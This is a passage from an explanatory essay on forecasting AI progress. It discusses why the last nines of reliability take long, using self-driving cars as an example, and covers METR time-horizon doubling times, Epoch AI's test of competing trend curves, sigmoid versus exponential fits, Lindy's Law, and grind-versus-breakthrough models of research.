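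The largest problem, even when a score is sound, is that a saturated benchmark shows only that models can do the tasks on it, and a forecaster usually cares about something broader. Astra scored eight times as high as GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3, but TNW reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that combines many tests into one index, initially gave Astra 61, the same as the model it replaced. Either the index missed a real advance or much of the gain was specific to tasks like those on ARC-AGI-3, and both may be partly true.

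ARC Prize called Astra's result a major milestone and a step change in what leading models can do. In the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. But ARC Prize also wrote that it was "not claiming that it is AGI", and it had said at the test's launch that saturating it would not prove AGI. The games have fixed rules, definite goals and a narrow format, and ARC Prize says they don't represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recounts a similar warning from Chollet in 2024, after o3's success on the first test, that ARC-AGI was "not an acid test for AGI". ARC Prize is now considering how to test open-ended innovation and AI's ability to improve itself.

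## Why the last few percent can take longest

The biochemists who saw a small fraction of the genome sequenced and expected another century of work were too pessimistic. People make the opposite mistake when they expect to finish a system soon because it works nine times out of ten.

Programmers have joked about this for decades. *Bumper-Sticker Computer Science*, Bentley's 1985 magazine column of maxims, quotes Tom Cargill of Bell Labs as saying that the first 90% of the code takes the first 90% of the development time, and the remaining 10% takes the other 90%. Suppose a team plans to finish in ten months and has written 90% of the code after nine. The percent-complete formula gives one more month, but by Cargill's rule the team needs nine more. *Ninety-Ninety Rule*, an entry in a glossary of programmers' slang, also gives a gloomier law from the British computing pioneer Douglas Hartree,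 that the time left to finish a project tends to become constant.

Neither saying rests on measurements, and Bentley advised taking everything in his column with a grain of salt. Two other contributors suggest why Cargill's rule so often seems true. Mary Shaw of Carnegie Mellon University wrote that less than 10% of a program's code deals with its ostensible purpose, while the rest handles input and output, checks data and does other housekeeping. A demonstration can leave out most of this housekeeping. Larry Bernstein of Bell Communications Research estimated that a bug takes ten times as much effort to find and fix once customers have the program as during system testing.

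### Dreyfus and the first step

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made a more basic objection in a 1965 paper for the RAND Corporation. Across AI, he saw dramatic early success on simple tasks followed by diminishing returns and disappointment. In machine translation, researchers had a working mechanical dictionary by 1954. Five government agencies then spent about $16 million over ten years, but programs still couldn't choose the right word from its context.

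Some researchers of the time defined progress as movement towards the ultimate goal. Dreyfus replied that by this definition the first man to climb a tree could claim progress towards flight to the moon. Giving a percent-complete figure means assuming that the work so far lies on a route that reaches the goal. If it doesn't, the true fraction may be zero even if the results are impressive. Dreyfus later called this mistake the first-step fallacy, a term he credited to the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel.

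*AI prediction case study 2* classifies Dreyfus's forecast as partly an outside view, like Hanson's. The forecast has a similar weakness, because we can't tell from a record of stalled projects whether a particular one will stall. In chess, the early approach eventually worked. The AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world champion within ten years, but in 1965 no program could play even at amateur level. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion in 1997, thirty years late, by searching through possible moves as the early programs had, on vastly faster hardware. Dreyfus was right that early success gave no basis for Simon's date.

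### Counting nines

Even when the route is right, the last few percent can take years. Suppose a system's error rate halves every T years. Getting from an error rate of e₀ down to e₁ then takes

time = T × log₂(e₀/e₁)

Going from 90% success to 99% cuts the error rate from 10% to 1%, and going from 99% to 99.9% cuts it from 1% to 0.1%. Each step is a tenfold reduction, which engineers call "a nine", and takes 3.3 halvings. But the first step adds nine percentage points to the success rate, while the second adds only 0.9. The table assumes that the system fails every time at the start and that its error rate halves every year.

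| Success rate | Failures per 10,000 attempts | Points gained since previous row | Years since start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1,000 | 90 | 3.3 |
| 99% | 100 | 9 | 6.6 |
| 99.9% | 10 | 0.9 | 10.0 |
| 99.99% | 1 | 0.09 | 13.3 |

If customers need 99.99% success, the project will take another ten years after reaching 90%. A forecaster who treats 90% success as 90% complete would expect it to take about four more months. Measured in nines, the project is a quarter complete at 90%, and the percent-complete formula correctly gives ten more years. Benchmark scores follow the same pattern at the upper end of their S-curve, because close to 100% each additional nine raises the log-odds by almost the same amount.

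The constant halving time may be too optimistic. Engineers usually fix the most common causes of failure first, which leaves many rare ones. Testing also gets harder. At 99.99% reliability, a system fails once in 10,000 attempts on average, and a team needs about 30,000 attempts without a failure to be 95% confident that the system is that reliable.

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, called this process a "march of nines" in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that every nine takes the same amount of work, and that a demonstration that works 90% of the time has only the first nine. He guessed that his team had gained two or three nines in about five years. If so, each nine took an average of 20–30 months, and the error rate halved every six to nine months.

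### Self-driving cars

Karpathy dates the first demonstrations of self-driving to the 1980s, including a Carnegie Mellon University truck that drove itself on roads in 1986. Around 2014, a friend took him for a drive around Palo Alto in a car from what is now Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company. He remembers the drive as perfect, and he thought the technology was very close. Nine years later, Waymo was giving 10,000 rides a week.

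Others were much more confident in public. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said in 2019 that the company would have over a million robotaxis on the road the following year. General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi company, Cruise, in 2024.

Extrapolating exponential growth also failed. Waymo's weekly rides rose from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, doubling about every five months. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* suggested that at this rate the company could reach a million weekly rides by early 2026. *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026) put the actual figure at just over 400,000 in February 2026. Over the ten months from April 2025, the doubling time had lengthened to roughly 15 months.

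Driverless taxis are nevertheless a real business by late 2026. Waymo operates in 15 US cities and gave 15 million rides in 2025, more than three times as many as the year before. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, cites state regulator data showing that Waymo gave about 357,000 rides a week in California in September, 50% more than a year earlier. But its cars had no rider aboard for 47.9% of the miles they drove there in the third quarter. The Alphabet division that includes Waymo and other businesses lost $2.05 billion that quarter on revenue of $372 million.

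Waymo reports that over more than 270 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas to June 2026, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse. The 95% figure is based on very few crashes. It amounts to 55 fewer, which implies that Waymo's cars had about three where human drivers would have had 58.

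Independent researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found a smaller advantage in earlier data. Over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers, as described in Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). In Austin, one of the four cities studied, Waymo's rate was higher than the human rate. The cars also travel only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped, according to Quartz (2026), and Waymo halted freeway driving for more than two months in 2026.

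Waymo's number of nines depends on what counts as a failure. In the table, each mile is one attempt and the number of nines is −log₁₀ of the failure rate, so a 99% success rate is two nines and 99.9% is three.

| Failure | Miles per failure | Nines |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo's remote staff have to help the car | About 200 | 2.3 |
| The car touches anything, however lightly | About 167,000 | 5.2 |
| Serious-injury crash, human benchmark | About 4.7 million | 6.7 |
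| Serious-injury crash, Waymo | About 90 million | 8 |

The first two rows come from Hubbard's California figures for the third quarter, and the others from Waymo's own comparison. On serious injuries, Waymo is better than human drivers by more than a nine. On driving without help, it has just over two nines, and that rate didn't change between the second and third quarters, while collisions per mile fell by about 40%. We should therefore expect the date when cars are safer than people to be very different from the date when they need no staff.

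Karpathy told Patel that self-driving was still nowhere near done, because Waymo had few cars, they weren't economical, and people in remote centres helped them. Waymo has since grown a good deal, which weakens the first objection, but the other two still stand. Karpathy also sets a demanding goal, self-driving so widespread that people no longer need a driving licence.

### The gap between 50% and 80%

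METR's time horizons show how much a higher standard of reliability costs for AI models. METR put Claude Mythos Preview's horizon at no less than 16 hours at 50% success, but at only 3 hours 6 minutes at 80%. For the model's successors to do 16-hour tasks at 80%, the 80% horizon has to grow about fivefold:

log₂(16/3.1) ≈ 2.4 doublings

At four months per doubling, that takes about nine and a half months. METR gives the 50% horizon only as a minimum, so the gap could be wider. If the horizon were actually 24 hours, the gap would be almost three doublings, or about a year.

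The answer also depends on the doubling time. The gap equals about eight months of progress at a doubling time of 3.5 months, METR's estimate for 2024–2025, and nearly 17 months at the older figure of seven months. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the top of the range is uncertain. The calculation also assumes that both horizons grow at the same rate. If developers improve reliability faster than they extend the length of tasks models can sometimes do, the gap will shrink.

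METR's formula can extend the calculation to success rates above 80%. The odds of failure on a task of length t are (t/h)^β, where h is the 50% time horizon, and these two horizons imply a β of about 0.84. Every tenfold reduction in the odds of failure requires a time horizon about 15 times as long, which takes nearly four doublings, or about 16 months. If h doubles at a steady rate, each additional nine of reliability takes the same time, as in Karpathy's description. Models would reach 99% success on 16-hour tasks more than two and a half years after reaching 50%.

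That last figure is much less trustworthy than the nine months. On the same curve, Mythos Preview's horizon at 99% would be about four minutes, and Nguyen and Fithian found that in this range, longer tasks are hardly any harder for an AI. The data also contain too few tasks to measure such high reliability. Even if a model passed all 228, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that it succeeds on at least about 98.7% of similar tasks.

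### When the last few percent matter less

Many uses don't require several nines of reliability. Karpathy himself exempts "vibe coding", in which people have AI write casual software without examining the code closely. Waymo's service shows that even a safety-critical product can reach the market while still needing help every 200 miles, if people can handle the exceptions. Similarly, a company might have AI process most of its invoices and send the doubtful ones to staff. It would get much of the benefit years before the AI could do the whole job alone.

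Retrying can also make up for low reliability. If a model succeeds half the time, attempts are independent and a check always catches failures, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − 0.5ⁿ

Three attempts give an 87.5% chance of at least one success, and seven give 99.2%. On these assumptions, a user who can make three attempts doesn't need to wait nine months for a model that reaches 80% in one.

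Real checks make mistakes, however. Suppose a check accepts every correct answer but also accepts a wrong one with probability q. If the model keeps trying until an answer passes, the chance that the accepted answer is correct is

p/(p + (1 − p)q)

where p is the model's success rate on each attempt. With p at 50% and q at 10%, this is 91%, and allowing more attempts doesn't raise it. A better check does, since cutting q to 1% brings the figure to 99%. Attempts may not be independent either. An 80% success rate can mean that a model solves every task four times out of five, or that it always solves four tasks in five and never solves the fifth. Retrying is useless in the second case. It is also useless when the first failure does the damage, as in a car crash.

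AI has passed human level in some fields without a slow finish. Google DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo beat the European champion in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, five months later. Even the best humans play well short of perfectly, so AlphaGo could surpass them without eliminating its last errors. Models also saturated FrontierMath Tier 4, a mathematics benchmark, within 14 months of its release. But mathematics problems have definite answers and failed attempts harm nobody, so progress on them is a poor guide to work that has no definite answers and where failure can do harm.

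Patel suggested another reason why other uses of AI might avoid the long delay seen in driving. Much of that time went into basic perception and common sense, which today's general models already have. Using them in a new field might be more like taking an existing self-driving car to another city. An extra copy of a model also costs far less than an extra car. Karpathy agreed that software spreads much more easily than anything physical, but he doubted that general models already provide so much of what a new field needs, because they still make many mistakes.

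### Telling the two cases apart

| What to look at | Expect a slow finish if | Expect a quick finish if |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a failure | One failure can injure people or leak private data | A failure wastes only time and computing |
| Checking | Errors come to light after the damage | A reliable check comes before anyone uses the result |
| Remaining failures | Engineers keep finding new kinds | A few known causes account for most of them |
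| Help from people | The system has to handle every case alone | Staff can take over the difficult cases |
| Reliability needed | Several nines above the present level | Close to the present level |
| Time per nine | Each has taken longer than the last | Each has taken about as long or less |

The last row is the easiest to test, because it needs only a record of failure rates over several years. If the first nine of reliability took two years and the second took four, a forecaster shouldn't allow only two for the third. The remaining failures are worth examining too, because they may be a different kind of problem, as the genome's repetitive regions were.

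The same occupation can contain both cases. A programmer's prototype fits the right-hand column, while Karpathy puts production software with self-driving, because one mistake can expose millions of people's personal data. Patel added that AI writes code so quickly that, even with an error rate as low as a careful driver's, it could make a serious mistake much more often than every few years. Many AI experiments also belong on the right, since a failed run mostly wastes computing time. But steps that nobody has automated could delay the research as a whole.

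## Judging whether a trend is speeding up or about to flatten

Any forecast that counts doublings depends on the doubling time. A 16-fold increase in the time horizon takes more than two years at METR's older figure of seven months, and about one year at its fastest recent figure. The increase may never happen if growth is about to flatten.

### METR's doubling times

In METR's original series, the time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks and compared the trends.

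| Models released since | Doubling time, original 170 tasks | Doubling time, larger set of 228 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

In both columns, growth is faster when the starting year is later. The time horizon rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, doubling every 174 days on average. It then rose to 214 minutes for GPT-5 less than six months later, doubling every 89 days on average.

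The choice of tasks also affects the result. On the larger set, METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. Lower early estimates and higher late ones make the trend line steeper. METR thinks the added tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulty. The 131-day estimate has a confidence interval of 107 to 161 days, so "about four months" is a fair summary for the years since 2023. The 89-day estimate covers a shorter period.

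METR has also been running out of hard tasks. Only 31 of the 228 take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those. In November 2026 it published a broader set of measurements in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026). The update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse at work that requires judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

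### Checking the measurements

In their October 2026 reanalysis, Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth in time horizons. Their statistical models ignore release dates, so the method alone can't create a smooth trend over time. Their estimates differ from METR's mainly for AI models with time horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, many of them from the GPT-4 era. For the strongest models, the two sets of estimates are nearly the same.

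They warn that the nearly straight relation between the logarithm of human time and difficulty may not continue beyond about 30 hours, where the current set of tasks stops. If 100-hour tasks turn out to be hardly more difficult for an AI than 30-hour ones, the time horizon will jump without much gain in ability. If they are far more difficult, the trend will appear to stall. Someone who assumes the relation stays straight could easily mistake either result for a change in AI progress.

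The human completion times are another source of error. METR treats each as exact, although for 29% of the tasks it had to use an expert's estimate or something similar instead of proper timings. When ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, added this uncertainty to METR's analysis, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The time horizons themselves changed more. Counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would change them by a factor of 2.3.

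The doubling time is more reliable because an error that multiplies every human time by the same factor moves the line up or down on a logarithmic chart without changing its slope. An error that grows with task length would change the slope. For example, if METR gave the hardest tasks to its most skilled people, the times for those tasks are too short, and time horizons have grown faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this without more data from METR.

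### Epoch AI's test of eight curves

A shorter doubling time in recent years could be a lasting acceleration or a run of good models. In April 2026, Epoch AI tested this by checking which of eight curves best predicted held-back results. The four measures it used were the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and the mathematics and WeirdML indexes described earlier. A straight line in the logarithm of the time horizon means the horizon itself is growing exponentially, so acceleration on that measure means growth faster than exponential.

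In the formulas, y is the score, t is time in years, and the other letters are numbers that the fit has to find.

| Curve | Formula | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | a + bt | Constant pace |
| Reasoning split | Two separate lines | One pace for reasoning models, another for the rest |
| Line with at most one bend | a + bt, with b changing once | One change of pace, at a date the data choose |
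| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t) | Gentle acceleration |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Steady acceleration |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p | Acceleration that depends on p |
| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | Pace grows by a constant percentage |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Score becomes infinite at time t₀ |

Epoch AI fitted each curve to the data up to a cutoff (June 2024 for the ECI) and used it to predict the later scores. It then added one observation and repeated the process until the data ran out. It judged the curves mainly by their root mean square error over the following six months, which is the square root of the average squared miss and so gives large misses extra weight. This kind of test helps detect a flexible curve that fits past data closely by following random bumps, because such a curve tends to predict badly.

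More frequent releases can make progress look faster than it is. Epoch AI therefore prepared the data in four ways, including one that connects successive record-setting models with lines. Its main conclusions held in all four versions. It also removed observations to see whether a different curve would fit best.

On the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index, separating reasoning models from other models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, began with a one-off jump in performance and then improved about two to three times as fast as other models. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so Epoch AI doesn't claim a precise growth rate. It also can't attribute the faster progress to reasoning alone, because developers began to use more computing power for each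 answer and more reinforcement learning within the same few months.

On the WeirdML index, a single straight line predicted best. Epoch AI suggests this may be because recent reinforcement learning has not focused on conditions as restrictive as WeirdML's, but it also had little earlier data for detecting a change. It cautions that the acceleration on the other three measures, which mostly cover programming and mathematics, may not extend to tasks that are harder to check. Forecasters should therefore be wary of applying the steeper slope to, say, negotiation or choosing which research to fund.

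Epoch AI put the reasoning split on its list in 2026, when everyone knew that reasoning models had mattered. A forecaster in early 2024 had no reason to include it. The test result is good evidence that progress on these measures sped up, but it offers little help in predicting when the pace will change next.

Lewis would object to the whole exercise, because without a scale that measures capability in equal units, nobody can tell whether progress is speeding up or the units are uneven. Three measures built in different ways agree, which makes it less likely that the apparent acceleration comes from the choice of scale. Their agreement doesn't rule that out, because all three rely on similar kinds of task.

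Each doubling of the time horizon corresponds to roughly 5 ECI points, according to Epoch AI. A doubling every seven months is therefore about 9 points a year, and a doubling every four months is about 15.

### A jump or a steeper slope?

In November 2026, METR found that Anthropic's scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, which raises the same question about a single company. The Indian Express reported that the figure comes from AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI, and has a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall estimate is wider, from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR warned that the index covers easily checked tasks and that the earlier period may have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary pace look like acceleration.

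The blogger thezvi accepts in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a single jump at Claude Mythos, with no other change of pace, could explain the results from public models alone. Adding Anthropic's unreleased models made that explanation much harder to defend and raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart in several ways and found that a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep also fits well.

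These readings lead to different dates. Suppose an index rises 15 points a year and the goal is 60 points away.

| What happened | Years to the goal |
|---|---|
| No change | 4.0 |
| One-off jump of 15 points, then the old pace | 3.0 |
| Pace rises 1.9-fold | 2.1 |
| Jump of 15 points, then a pace 1.63 times as fast | 1.8 |

A one-time jump in a trend brings every later milestone forward by the same amount, while a steeper slope brings distant milestones forward more than near ones. Mistaking one for the other therefore causes the largest errors in long forecasts.

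A company's trend can also differ from the field's. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam attributes much of Anthropic's public acceleration to catching up with competitors. Ajeya Cotra of METR has called for "a far greater quantity and quality of concrete evidence", according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

### A sigmoid fitted to METR's data

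In February 2026, Ge and colleagues argued that a curve that is about to flatten fits METR's data as well as an exponential does. They fitted a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, to the time horizons of 15 record-setting models, the latest from November 2025. The curve's turning point, where growth stops speeding up and begins to slow, fell on 6 June 2025. METR had also tried a sigmoid but found a turning point far in the future.

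The sigmoid's root mean square error against the measured time horizons was about 5 minutes, compared with 18 for METR's exponential. But the comparison favours the sigmoid, because Ge and colleagues fitted it to minimise errors in minutes, while METR had minimised errors in the logarithm of the time horizon. Early models barely affect an error measured in minutes. GPT-2's time horizon was about two seconds, so predicting zero for it would add almost nothing to a curve's error. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the two curves aren't directly comparable. They also tested both on the same data they had used for fitting.

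Their larger argument is about why growth looked exponential. They treat a model's time horizon as a product of two abilities:

h = γ₁ × b × (1 + γ₂ × r)

Here b is the ability of the base model, which comes from size, data and ordinary training, and r is the ability that reasoning training adds. For models without reasoning, r is zero. The constants γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each part contributes. Both b and r follow sigmoids over time, so reasoning can keep the total rising after the base flattens. When Ge and colleagues fitted this model, base ability passed its inflection point, where growth starts to slow, in November 2024, and reasoning was projected to reach its own in June 2026.

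They also proved that the product of several sigmoids with evenly spaced turning points grows exponentially until the first turning point, then more slowly as each component levels off, and stops growing after the last one. On this view, exponential progress needs a continuing supply of new components. Breakthroughs have been common for a decade, but there is no guarantee that they will continue.

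The simplified version used in the proof can't explain Epoch AI's result. The logarithm of a simple product of sigmoids is the sum of their logarithms, each of which always bends downwards. The product can therefore never speed up on a logarithmic scale, whereas the time horizon did after 2024. The fitted version can speed up because reasoning enters it only with the first reasoning model.

Ge and colleagues wanted to show how fragile the existing forecasts were. They wrote that they weren't offering a rigorous forecast themselves and that continued exponential growth was plausible. Later models are still a useful test of their single sigmoid. A sigmoid reaches half its ceiling at its turning point, which in their fit was June 2025. METR's original estimates for o3 and Grok 4, released a few weeks before and after that date, were 94 and 109 minutes, so the ceiling must be around 200 minutes.

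Claude Opus 4.5, which isn't among the 15 models, had already passed that level. METR originally estimated its time horizon at 289 minutes, with an interval of 110 to 1,268 minutes. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, according to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), and METR put Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, nearly five times the ceiling. These later estimates use the larger set of tasks, but switching to that set raised GPT-5's estimate by only 55%, far too little to explain the gap.

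The two-component model allowed more growth, because reasoning could still double after its turning point in 2026. METR's November finding that growth continues on checkable tasks is some evidence against an early plateau there too, but half a year is a short time to see one.

### Why early data can't show the ceiling

The failure of one sigmoid doesn't mean that the trend has no ceiling. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the reason for not fitting such curves: from the left side alone, small differences in the data lead to wildly different ceilings. The formula for a sigmoid shows why:

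P(t) = K/(1 + e^(−k(t − m)))

Far below the ceiling K, the exponential term is much larger than 1, and the formula is almost the same as

P(t) ≈ Ke^(−km) × e^(kt)

We can estimate the growth rate k and the product Ke^(−km) from the data, but not the ceiling K and the midpoint date m separately. Doubling the ceiling and moving the midpoint one doubling time later leaves the early curve unchanged.

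A sigmoid separates from the exponential it started on only as progress nears the ceiling. It falls below the exponential by a fraction equal to P/K, the share of the ceiling already reached. Suppose the time horizon is now 16 hours. If the ceiling is 160 hours, about four working weeks, the sigmoid is now 10% below the exponential. If the ceiling is 1,600 hours, most of a working year, it is 1% below. At four months per doubling, even the 10% shortfall puts the sigmoid only 18 days behind the exponential.

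Before its midpoint, a logistic curve falls short of an exponential trend by less than a factor of two, and METR couldn't detect such a difference from one model. Its January estimate for Opus 4.5 was 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729. By the time the shortfall reaches a factor of two, at most one doubling is left. METR rejects a logistic fit because it has seen no slowdown. That is a good reason not to announce a ceiling, but the data would look much the same a year or so before a plateau.

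### How long an unexplained trend should last

In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander agrees that every exponential eventually flattens, but objects to assuming that it is about to. United Nations forecasters have repeatedly predicted that falling birth rates were about to level off, and energy forecasters have done the same with growth in solar power. He puts Ge and colleagues' curve at the top of his list of such mistakes, but he calls it a prediction, and they didn't claim it was one.

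Alexander would prefer to predict a trend by understanding what produces it, as an engineer can work out the top speed of a type of jet engine. When nobody understands the process, he recommends Lindy's Law, the rule that a trend will probably last about as long again as it already has. Counting from 2019, the present era of AI has lasted seven years, so he expects about seven more. He puts the chance that it ends within two years at 22%.

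That figure follows from assuming that we are looking at the trend at a random moment in its life. Let t be its age now and T its total length. The share of its life already over, t/T, is then equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. T is greater than some length x exactly when t/T is less than t/x, so

P(T > x) = t/x, for any x above t

Statisticians call this a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1. The chance that the trend ends within the next s years is one minus the chance that it lasts longer than t + s:

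1 − t/(t + s) = s/(t + s)

With t = 7 and s = 2, this is 2/9, or 22%. The chance reaches 50% after seven more years and 75% after 21. "About as long again" must refer to the median, because the distribution's mean is infinite.

The figure is weak partly because it depends on when the trend began. Alexander notes that one could also start in 2017, which lowers the chance to 18%. But the faster growth that Epoch AI found began with reasoning models in September 2024. In December 2026 that trend is about two and a quarter years old, and the same formula gives a 47% chance that it ends within two years. The rule therefore suggests that AI progress in general will probably continue over that period, but that the recent faster pace is almost as likely to end as to continue.

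The exponent is another assumption, and Alexander himself wonders what a Pareto distribution means here. If the exponent is α, the chance that the trend ends within s years is 1 − (t/(t + s))^α. In Alexander's case, an exponent of 2 gives 40% and 0.5 gives 12%.

We probably aren't looking at a random moment either, because people pay attention to a trend after it has produced something impressive, which may be late in a period of fast growth. The rule also estimates only when a trend will end, and a trend can end by speeding up, so the 22% isn't the chance that AI progress stalls.

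Finally, nobody is completely ignorant about AI. OpenAI's spending projections, for example, imply slower growth in its computing power after about 2028. Alexander accepts that a sound model of such inputs is better than Lindy's Law. He says anyone who predicts a plateau should supply such a model or explain why the default doesn't apply. Anyone who predicts acceleration should give the same explanation.

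### When benchmark trends and office work diverge

A trend can be measured well and still not answer the forecaster's question. Naam compares benchmark extrapolations with data that OpenAI and Google have published on how their staff use AI. He estimates that models succeed 80% of the time on research tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Time horizons inferred from ECI scores are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or 20 months of progress if horizons double every four months.

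Part of the gap is expected, because METR times people who are new to a task, and specialists who know the project may be up to ten times as fast. That would leave a factor of three or four unexplained. More troublingly, Naam found that the time horizon at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the benchmark trend predicted, so the gap was widening.

Five months is a short period, and Naam adjusted OpenAI's figure upwards to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. As models improve, staff may also give them harder tasks of the same length, which would hide some progress. But his comparison fits METR's November results on judgement and Epoch AI's caution that the acceleration it found may not extend to work that software can't easily check.

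### Testing several curves

A forecaster can run a small version of Epoch AI's test with METR's published figures. Suppose it is August 2025 and GPT-5 has just reached a time horizon of 214 minutes. The forecaster could reasonably use any of three doubling times: 196 days, based on the whole series; 148 days, based on the average since GPT-4; or 89 days, based on the months since Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The forecaster then uses each one to predict the time horizons of Opus 4.5, released that November, and Opus 4.6, released the following February.

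| Doubling time | November 2025 | February 2026 | Average miss, in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 196 days | 5.2 hours | 6.8 hours | 0.4 |
| 148 days | 5.9 hours | 8.4 hours | 0.3 |
| 89 days | 8.3 hours | 14.6 hours | 0.5 |
| Measured | 5.3 hours | About 12 hours | – |

The slowest of the three trends was almost exactly right in November. By February it was the least accurate, and the fastest was the closest. The middle trend was the most accurate on average, but not by enough to discard the others. METR also corrected an error in its method in March 2026, so the last measurement isn't strictly comparable with the earlier ones.

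The general procedure is as follows.

1. Choose the measure, the scale and the starting date before fitting anything. Record how the answer changes with a different starting date.
2. Include a straight line, a line with a bend, at least one accelerating curve and at least one that flattens.
3. Hold back the latest results, predict them, and score the misses on the scale chosen at the start. Repeat this from several cutoffs.
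4. Keep every curve that predicts about as well as the best one. For a curve that flattens, try several ceilings, since the data can't choose among them.
5. Give the range of dates from the curves that remain, the chance that the trend changes first, and the kind of work that the measure covers.

Mythos Preview had a time horizon of 16 hours in spring 2026, so reaching 160 hours would take 3.3 more doublings. At the three doubling times, that would take 10, 16 or 21 months, putting the date between early 2027 and early 2028. It could come sooner, because 16 hours was a minimum. Lindy's Law, counting from 2019, gives about a one-in-five chance that the trend changes within those 21 months. The dates apply only to tasks that software can score.

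## Whether research advances by accumulated effort or by breakthroughs

Extrapolating a trend works only while whatever produced it continues. It is reasonable to expect this when progress comes from many people doing a lot of ordinary work, but risky when the goal depends on an idea nobody has had yet.

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, call progress by accumulated effort "grind" and progress by breakthroughs "insight". They argue that people predict grind fairly well. Project managers can often estimate how long a project will take, provided they aren't working on it themselves. Moore's law, the steady doubling of transistors on a chip, is the extreme example, because the efforts of many engineers average out to a predictable exponential trend. Their example of insight is proving the Riemann hypothesis, a 19th-century conjecture that is still unproved. Mathematicians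 seldom try to predict when someone will prove it. Predicting when someone will find a missing idea in AI may be even harder, since mathematicians at least know exactly what they want to prove.

Armstrong and Sotala accept a forecast based on grind only if the forecaster shows that grind is enough. Many of the forecasts they collected say that AI will arrive when computers match some property of the brain, such as its operations per second, but these forecasts often don't show that grind is enough.

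### Counting effort instead of years

If a goal needs a fixed amount of work, the forecaster should measure progress in work done. Let R be the work remaining, L the amount the team does per year now, and g the rate at which that amount grows. Then

remaining time = ln(1 + gR/L)/g

Suppose a project needs 1,000 researcher-years. It began with three or four people, grew by 20% a year, and employs 22 people after ten years. By then it has used about 100 researcher-years, so it is 10% complete, and the percent-complete formula gives 90 more years. With a constant staff of 22, the remaining 900 researcher-years would take 41 years. If the staff keeps growing by 20% a year (g = ln 1.2, or 0.18), they would take about 12 years. Doubling the project's total to 2,000 researcher-years would then add less than four years.

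### Waiting for an idea

Now suppose the goal needs one missing idea, and every year there is the same chance, p, that someone finds it. Call the expected wait W. One year passes in any case, and with probability 1 − p the wait starts again:

W = 1 + (1 − p)W

Solving this gives W = 1/p. If p is 5%, the expected wait is 20 years. Even after 30 years of failure, the expected remaining wait is still 20 years. A percent-complete figure means little here because there is no partial progress toward the idea.

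The wait can also be much shorter or longer than the average. With p at 5%, there is a 10% chance of finding the idea within about two years, a 50% chance within 13.5 years, and a 10% chance that it takes more than 45 years.

Nobody knows p, and a long run of failure is evidence that it is low. Suppose a forecaster starts out thinking that p is equally likely to be 10% or 1%, so the expected wait is the average of 10 and 100 years, or 55. Thirty years of failure would happen 4% of the time if p were 10% and 74% of the time if it were 1%. After those thirty years, the forecaster should be about 95% sure that p is 1%, and the expected remaining wait rises to 95 years.

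The chance of a breakthrough also depends on how many people are looking for it. If the search effort behind the 5% annual chance grew by 20% a year, the cumulative chance would reach 50% after about seven years instead of 13.5. So a forecaster can account for effort with breakthroughs too, by estimating the chance per researcher-year instead of per year.

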